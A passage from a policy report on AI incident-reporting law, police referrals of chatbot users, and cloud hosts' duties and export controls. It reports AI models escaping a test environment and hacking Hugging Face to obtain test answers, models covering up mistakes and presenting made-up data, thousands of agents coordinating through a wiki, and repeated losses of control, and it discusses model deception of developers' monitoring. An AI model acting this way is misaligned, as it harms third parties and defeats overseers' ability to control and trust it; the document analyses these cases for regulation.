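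The two cases also affect the design of a screening body. An agency that Congress creates to receive reports would probably count as part of the government, like NCMEC. Its assessors could safely read what a company's reviewer had already read, but might need a warrant, the user's consent or an emergency to open the rest of the account. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to view images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had opened. Other appeals courts disagree. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, having a company employee review the material protects both the user and any later prosecution.

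Compelled searches are sometimes constitutional. In *Skinner*, the court upheld the railway tests because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police without the patients' consent. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but it used the threat of arrest to do so.

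A legislature that required detection would therefore do better to separate it from punishment. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge to approve any use of a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself, while ordinary rules would govern its use as evidence of other crimes. They take the idea from American limits on using addiction-treatment records against patients. Such a rule would strengthen the argument that the searches exist to prevent harm, though a court might still reject that argument.

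It would also matter in cases like that of the Florida woman who says her chats with Claude were a diary. Some threat laws are written for words that another person received or could have seen, so a court may have to decide whether telling only a chatbot is enough. The police could still have visited her and asked about the gun without charging her for what she typed.

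## Reporting incidents to regulators

American companies are mostly free to decide whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, but developers of the most powerful models must already report some incidents to regulators. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these reports, the European Union has a similar rule, and a member of Congress has drafted a federal version. All five focus on disasters, dangerous capabilities and models that escape control. They usually don't require a company to report a user it catches planning a crime, whereas China's Article 14 makes the illegal use itself reportable.

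### Five rules compared

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

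Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for staff at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

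Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would have the Commerce Secretary decide which models and developers to cover.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
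| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Unconfirmed | Signed; core duties start on 1 January 2028 |
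| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Moran's federal draft | Developers the Commerce Secretary designates | Listed model behaviours, weight thefts, dangerous capabilities and near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Commerce Secretary | $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately | Draft of June 2026, not law |

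California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, which resembles an actual-knowledge trigger. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour deadline in Illinois starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A developer there cannot postpone its report by investigating until it is certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the Illinois duties that begin in 2028.

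California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it can fine only "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer could ignore the duty without risking that fine.

A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Illinois requires much the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the EU code, by contrast, a company must explain the chain of events and the root cause, and list the corrective measures it has taken or recommends.

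California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many incidents developers have reported.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. They write for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. The definition covers four kinds of event:

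- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

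Loss of control and deception concern the model's own conduct, and weight theft is an attack on the developer. The developer will therefore have to report an ordinary user's misuse of a working service only if it amounts to a catastrophe.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

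A nerve agent attack that killed 60 people would meet this test if the model had helped make the agent. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage would not meet it if a hacker had directed the model at every step, because a human was overseeing the attack. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had Claude carry out most of the attack, so that case came closer, but Anthropic would have had to report it only if the damage had passed one of the thresholds.

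The Tumbler Ridge shooting had too few victims to reach SB 53's threshold, and a shooting by a person is not on the law's list of conduct. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either. It requires reports to the police about imminent death only when the event is already a critical safety incident, so it does not cover a user who types a threat into a chat window.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has the same limit. It covers staff who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, when they disclose either a danger arising from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. An employee who bypassed a manager to report a single would-be killer would have to rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

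### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

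The EU rule covers far more misuse than the state laws do, because one death is enough to require a report and an indirect contribution can suffice. Signatories to the code have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

The definition still requires harm to have happened. It is also unclear when a user's crime counts as an "incident" of the AI system. If a chatbot recommends a weapon and the user kills someone with it, the chatbot has plausibly contributed to the death. If the user only vented to the chatbot before the killing, the provider could say that its system worked normally and did not lead to the death.

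### Three cases of misuse

| Case | The three state laws | EU AI Act and code | Moran's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tries to break into a hospital's computers with the model's help, and fails | Not reportable | Probably not reportable unless the attacker got in | Reportable if the attempt reveals a dangerous enough capability |
| A user kills one person after using a chatbot | Not reportable | Reportable if the chatbot contributed | Not reportable unless the Secretary adds such cases |
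| A user asks for help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards block the request | Not reportable | Not reportable | Usually not reportable |

In the foiled cyberattack, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the state laws do not apply. Under the EU code, reporting depends on when the attack failed. If the hospital's defences stopped it at the first step, there was no breach. If the attacker was inside its systems for a day before the developer closed the account, the breach may be serious enough to report within five days.

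Moran's draft differs by covering what a model can do as well as what has happened. A developer would have to report capabilities that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or important software, if their scale, speed or sophistication could seriously endanger national security or the public. A model would probably reveal such a capability by finding and combining several unknown flaws in hospital software, but not by writing a clumsy phishing email.

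Of the five rules, only the EU's clearly could apply to the single killing. The company would have ten days to report, but it may first learn from the police or a newspaper that its chatbot was involved. The report would therefore reach the regulator after the death, though it might help prevent another by showing which safeguard failed.

The state and EU rules don't cover the blocked weapons request because no harm occurred. Moran's near-miss clause covers serious incidents that were likely to happen and were prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards". A request that the developer's own filter stopped is therefore not a near miss. But if the filter failed and the model gave a usable recipe to someone who lacked the skill to follow it, the developer would have to report the incident.

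That is a sensible distinction. A regulator learns little from a filter that works, but a failure that caused no damage only by luck is a warning that the next user might cause some. The drawback is that the clause also excludes a hundred blocked requests from one determined group, which could be very important to the authorities.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first hard test of these laws involved a model's own conduct rather than misuse. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, when, without being told to, they left the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

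Arnold and Llerena asked whether the state laws required a report and concluded that they arguably did not. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so weight theft, catastrophe and loss of control all drop out. That leaves deception, for which each condition is open to dispute:

1. The models must have deceived their developer. They tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available, and the public facts did not show whether they tried to hide it.
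2. The test must not have been designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability on a contained task and, as far as outsiders know, had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
3. The behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

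They object that a company often cannot tell whether these conditions are met until it has investigated, although reports are meant to bring out that information. This serious flaw matters for misuse too. If the duty to report begins only once a developer knows how much a model contributed to an attack, the developer will often decide that it does not know yet.

On 23 July the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it of a cyber incident, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Officials said that both developers had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission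 could not yet enforce the rules, because its powers to do so began on 2 August.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. OpenAI's test included one released model, but if a company's unreleased model attacked someone on its own, the company could argue that Article 55 did not apply.

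The EU's reporting threshold has already caused trouble. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a later security incident, known as RubyGems, though the two were in contact about it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

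OpenAI filed an incident report about thousands of its agents that had used a German wiki as a noticeboard between May and July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In a published investigation of the case, four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. By October, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers disputed how far the EU AI Act reaches.

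On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims. If the count is right, the state learned of these near misses by questioning the company, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

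### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI has begun to publish some incidents itself. In September it released six reports on what it called "concerning" behaviour, including agents that covered up mistakes and presented made-up data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. It also said it would draft standards for when and how to report such incidents, and that it wanted the rest of the AI industry to be able to use them, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI cited its framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals in its reply to Bonta's suit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

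A company can start reporting incidents voluntarily much sooner than a legislature can pass a law, and it can describe events that no statute covers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, which a short statutory report would not have required.

OpenAI chooses what to publish. The six published reports and the more than 80 losses of control may reflect different definitions, and outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures. Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because disclosing failures attracts more scrutiny than keeping quiet. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage only if competitors adopted them too, which gives OpenAI a good reason to want them and regulators a good reason to make them compulsory.

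The framework covers only agents that act against the company's wishes, so it leaves out misuse by users. OpenAI describes misuse in separate threat reports, where it again chooses which cases to include. A common standard for reporting misuse would need to specify at least which crimes count, how much the model must have contributed, and whether to include blocked attempts.

### Widening what counts

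Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from a report. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Regulators could adjust the list as some events became familiar, and investigate when a report left important questions unanswered.

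This would cover some misuse, because a developer would have to report a user who got a model to carry out a kind of attack nobody thought it could, whatever the damage. It would leave out most violent users, since a man who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his neighbour reveals nothing new about the model. Police referrals deal with that danger, and extending the incident rule to include it would send regulators many private conversations they have no power to act on.

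Arnold and Llerena also recommend passing reports to federal agencies and sharing selected information with allies, because a state emergency agency may lack both the expertise and the authority to deal with a threat to national security. They criticise state laws that restrict how companies' assessments of their internal models can be shared.

California is considering a wider duty. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which required state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The recommendations had to include ways to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies consulted four outside experts and met the deadline.

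A report described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* recommends widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Its recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers could challenge such an order in court while obeying it.

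UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that none of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January, so Becerra may decide whether to sign a bill. The order responded to attacks by runaway agents, and its request for wider reporting concerned loss of control. If the legislature follows the order closely, California will learn more about what models do on their own but little more about human misuse.

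The main difficulty with near misses is their number. If Anthropic had to report each of its 11.4 million account bans from the first half of 2026 and officials spent one minute on each report, reading them would take 190,000 hours, a year's work for more than 100 people. The important cases would also be hard to find.

A better rule for misuse would require a developer to report a case individually if the model gave substantial help with a grave crime, such as an attack on a hospital or work on a biological weapon, even if the crime failed. The developer would report blocked attempts as quarterly totals, with a separate warning if it saw one group trying repeatedly. Large developers already send California quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so reporting these totals would add little work.

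### An early notice and a fuller report

A short reporting deadline helps a regulator warn other targets, but it takes staff away from stopping the attack, and the first account is often wrong. If a detailed report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the incident is over or when officials ask for one. They would reserve the fastest reports for the few incidents that need an urgent response.

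The EU code already requires a signatory to update the AI Office at least every four weeks after its initial report until it resolves the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Moran's draft would also require supplementary reports, and would direct the Secretary to write rules that let companies report before they have all the facts. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to, so a developer could comply by filing one short statement and never tell the state what went wrong.

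In a misuse case, the developer could use the first notice to report what the attacker is doing, which kinds of organisation are at risk and whether it has halted the activity. It could explain in the later report how the attacker got past the safeguards. Separating the two would also protect the delayed ban discussed earlier, because the regulator would know that the developer was still watching the attacker's other accounts, and the regulator could keep the notice confidential.

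Reporting would also be more burdensome for companies if every government designed its own form. After a cyberattack that blacked out a city and killed people, a developer could have to report to the EU within two days, to New York and Illinois within three, and, under Moran's draft, to the federal government within seven. California's deadline would be between one and 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated rule then also complies with the state's reporting duty.

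### A safe harbour for incident reports

A company that reports its own failure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The figure of more than 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint, for example, came from OpenAI. OpenAI may have had little choice, because Bonta's office had subpoenaed it in October, but the next company to notice a near miss may decide to describe it more vaguely or not to investigate it.

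SB 53 keeps reports out of public records and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on, but it does not stop the state from using a report against the company that sent it. Moran's draft would bar anyone from using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

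The draft keeps three exceptions. Agencies could use a report to respond to a danger to the public or national security, and the Secretary could use it to punish a developer for breaking the reporting rules. A victim could still sue over the incident by proving the facts with other evidence. These exceptions prevent a developer from escaping all liability by filing a report, but the ban on using reports to regulate is too broad. If ten reports showed that a developer's filter kept failing in the same way, officials could respond to the immediate danger, but the developer could challenge any lasting rule based on those reports. It would be enough to keep the report itself out of lawsuits and reduce penalties for companies that report promptly.

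Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. They propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of what they report so that those that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage.

Moran's safe harbour protects developers but not their users. Each report would have to include any "known or suspected threat actor", and the Secretary could share it with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The limits on use would still apply after the report is shared, but they only prevent its use against the developer. A report naming a customer could therefore become a police referral without the human review, published criteria or later notice that Cheon and colleagues want for referrals. An incident law should require companies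 to replace users' names with codes, and let officials obtain a name only under the rules that govern reports to the police.

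## What cloud hosts can see, stop and report

The American and European incident-reporting laws apply to companies that develop or provide models. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, no developer sees the conversations. The cloud host may then be the only business able to interrupt any misuse, although it knows far less about its customers' work than a chatbot company does.

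### What a host knows

Hosts collect information so that they can bill customers, keep machines running and catch fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on hosts' privacy policies and interviews with six hosts. A host typically knows a customer's name, address and payment details, and the network addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data passes between them.

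A host can see where a machine sends internet traffic and how much it sends, though encryption usually hides the contents. Complaints are often more useful than this traffic data. Public registers show which company operates each internet address, so a hospital under attack can identify the host the attack is coming from and complain to it.

Hosts ordinarily do not inspect their customers' code or data. A host may know that a customer ran eight AI chips all weekend without knowing whether the model on them was summarising contracts or writing malware. With confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, the host's own staff cannot read the data.

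### When the host also runs the model

A customer who rents a bare machine installs and controls the software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to finished models through their own platforms, where the host's systems receive every prompt and return the answer. The host can therefore screen prompts with classifiers and refuse individual requests. Microsoft, for example, has run automated abuse detection on the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, with human review of some flagged prompts.

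A host that runs a model this way can see and stop about as much as a developer can, and the law should give it similar duties. Heim and colleagues exclude such hosts from their definition of a compute provider, so their conclusions about what hosts can see apply to rented machines.

The platforms also add another company between the developer and the user. If the homework tutor bought its OpenAI model through Microsoft instead of directly, a pupil's threat might pass through Microsoft's classifiers and never reach OpenAI's. A statute that gave the duty to "the developer" would then apply to OpenAI, which had not seen the threat. The duty to review flags should fall on whichever company runs the detector, and that company should have to alert any other company in the chain that controls something it cannot stop itself.

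### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud hosts as intermediaries, much as they use banks to check for money laundering and airlines to check passengers. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for hosts and judge how feasible each was in 2024.

| Role | What the host does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Good against opportunists, inadequate against expert state-backed hackers |
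| Record keeper | Keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing they use | High, since hosts already keep most of them |
| Verifier | Checks a customer's identity and whether its computing matches what it has declared | Likely for identity and for very large jobs; impossible for code or data without reading them |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account; impossible for one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

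Their proposal is mainly about large companies that train or run the most advanced models. For example, they want hosts to catch a developer that trains a model without telling the government. They would leave most small customers alone, though people who misuse finished models are usually small customers.

Two of the roles are still useful against them. Records can help police with a warrant connect a past attack to a person. Account-level enforcement can stop an attack in progress, because the host controls the machine. The host cannot easily switch off the dangerous model alone, so its halt will often stop more of the customer's other work than a developer's would.

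Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts verify less risky activity with spot checks and continuously monitor only riskier work. They also keep verification separate from enforcement. A host might cut off a customer because of police intelligence, or respond to a failed check by asking for an explanation.

### Inferring a workload without reading it

A very large training job in 2024 was recognisable because it used tens of thousands of AI chips at a fairly constant rate, its machines exchanged data in regular patterns, and little traffic went to the outside internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, has to exchange messages with its users.

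Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts identify workloads as follows:

1. The host lists the combinations of chips it rents out that could train an advanced model efficiently.
2. It collects technical readings from known jobs on those machines.
3. It sets thresholds, or trains a classifier, to tell one type of job from another.
4. It verifies the identity of each customer who wants such a machine and asks what the customer will use it for.
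5. It compares the readings with the customer's answer and investigates if they do not match.

One set of classifiers trained on readings from a research computer distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Others did about as well on different kinds of computing, some using only power consumption data. But the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and commercial customers' jobs vary far more. Even with a 5% error rate, a host that classified 1,000 large jobs would mislabel about 50, which may be too many if each error could lead to a report.

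The size of a job is easier to estimate than its type:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 750 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and utilisation is 40%. The job then uses about 8 × 10^23 operations. If the host does not know the utilisation, it can assume 100% and get an upper limit of about 2 × 10^24. Either figure shows that the customer could not have trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations in that month.

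Customers find it very hard to falsify the billing records behind this calculation. They can more easily give a false name, disguise a job (which slows it somewhat), or split it among several hosts, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts use common reporting standards so that someone can add the pieces together.

Later work has weakened the assumption that training a large model requires chips in the same place. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. A host may therefore see only a fragment of a medium-sized training job. INTELLECT-1 used less than a thousandth of California's compute threshold, so it does not show that anyone can train the most advanced models this way.

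A bigger limitation for detecting misuse is that none of these measurements reveals a customer's purpose. A criminal running an open-weight model on eight chips looks much like a small business doing the same.

### The American proposal of January 2024

Know-your-customer rules make a supplier verify who its customers are and keep records of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would apply them to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a host would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and network addresses. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a business customer or exercised substantial control over it. The host would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer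 last used it.

Hosts would have to make foreign resellers do the same. A host that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The rules would stop applying to a customer once the host had established that the customer and all its owners were American. They would therefore provide no records about American criminals, and a foreign criminal could avoid them by using a convincing stolen American identity.

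Under the proposal's main reporting duty, a host would have 15 days to report a deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The host would identify the customer and give the estimated number of training operations, the training dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The Department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

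"Knowledge" triggers these reports, and it includes awareness of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). Officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. The duty would cover a foreign company training a model for honest purposes, but not a hacker running an existing model.

The proposal would require hosts to tell the Department how they report suspected cyberattacks to the authorities, but it would not require them to report any, except under a provision about foreign resellers.

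The Department could also order halts. If it had reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person had a pattern of using American hosts for cyberattacks, it could prohibit that person's accounts or impose conditions on them. It could do the same for accounts in a foreign country where a significant number of people obtained or offered American computing for attacks. It would have to consult other departments and publish its reasons in an unclassified document. An order would last at most 365 days unless renewed. Hosts would have 180 days to comply, which is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

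An optional part of the proposal comes closer to a halt-and-report duty. A host could avoid the identification rules if it persuaded the Department that it ran a good programme for detecting abuse. Under the programme, the host would look for red flags, such as odd activity or a complaint from a victim, and respond appropriately. It could watch the account, contact the customer, change the passwords, suspend the account, notify the police or do nothing. That flexibility is sensible because attackers often use hijacked accounts, whose owners need help rather than a ban.

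A host that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal has not become law. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and President Trump had by then revoked the executive order that called for its training reports. The other order behind the proposal, which Trump issued in January 2021, concerns customer identification. A draft House bill from January 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have told Commerce to make hosts verify their foreign customers and pass some of the results to intelligence agencies. That instruction would have been largely redundant if the 2024 rule had taken effect.

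### Export controls on rented chips

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, did not treat cloud computing as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains.

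On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access too. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers foreign persons' access to controlled items through a network if Commerce finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, cited automated cyberattacks and hacking tools as examples of dangerous uses. BIS could require a licence before a host rented out the chips, but the bill would not itself require a host to look for attacks or report them.

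The House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but it died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act was not one of them.

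On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H100 chips.

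The rule also requires a data centre to get a licence before it begins serving such a company above the threshold, even if the chips have already arrived and someone else imported them. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

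WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, and it had supported the House bill, apparently believing it needed a new law. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule.

The November rule can force a host to stop serving a customer because of who owns the customer and how much computing it gets, regardless of the customer's conduct. It covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips for weather forecasting but not a Russian gang that uses eight for extortion, because eight chips is far below the threshold.

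A different bill, the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), was introduced on 30 June and would let hosts voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Josh Gottheimer's office explains in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* that current law generally forbids companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, which makes reporting suspicions legally risky.

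The Stored Communications Act has exceptions for emergencies and for providers protecting their own rights or property, but neither clearly covers a customer who is quietly stealing another company's data. The bill would fill part of that gap, but a host would still be unsure what it could report about a criminal with no foreign connection.

### Europe's conditional protection

European law puts pressure on hosts through liability. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content or activity that a customer stores on its service if it does not actually know about it. Once it knows, it stays protected only if it promptly removes the material or disables access. In claims for damages, it can also lose protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

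The threat of liability gives a host a strong reason to act on a warning, although the article does not directly order a halt. A host that ignores a warning loses a defence, but the injured party must still prove a claim under national law.

Under Article 16, a victim's complaint gives a host knowledge of illegal activity if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A hospital's complaint that includes logs of a break-in, with times and the attacking address, would probably meet that test, but a message claiming only that "someone on your network is hacking us" probably would not.

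The Act also gives hosts less reason to stay ignorant, because they do not lose protection merely for searching for illegal content in good faith. Article 18 separately requires hosts, including companies that rent out servers, to report suspected threats to life.

A cloud host can meet its obligation by stopping the machine that is carrying out the attack. The attack is the illegal activity, and a criminal's use of an open-weight model doesn't make the model illegal, so the host has no reason to search for other customers who run it.

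### A cyberattack from rented machines

Suppose a criminal rents a server with eight AI chips through a reseller, using a stolen credit card. He installs an open-weight model and has it search hospitals' networks for weaknesses. The model breaks into one network and begins to copy patient records.

The model's prompts and answers stay on the server, so the host cannot normally read them. It might notice the server contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses, which is typical of a search for weaknesses, but security firms also do this with permission. If the criminal routes the attack through hijacked home computers, the host sees connections only to those computers, and the hospital sees one of their addresses instead of the host's.

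The bank that issued the stolen card may be the first to report a problem. A payment dispute gives the reseller a reason to look at the account, although it does not reveal a cyberattack. The hospital has the best evidence once it notices the break-in.

| Party | What it could notice | What it could stop | Whether it must report the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the model | Nothing, unless someone tells it | New downloads from its own page | No, unless the harm is great enough for the incident laws that cover it |
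| Host | Unusual traffic and complaints | The server, or the reseller's whole account | Generally not in the US; in the EU, if it suspects a crime threatening life or safety |
| Reseller | The false identity and the disputed payment | The criminal's account | The same as the host, if it provides the hosting service |
| Hospital | The break-in and the address it came from | The connection to its own network | Often, under rules on breaches of patient data |

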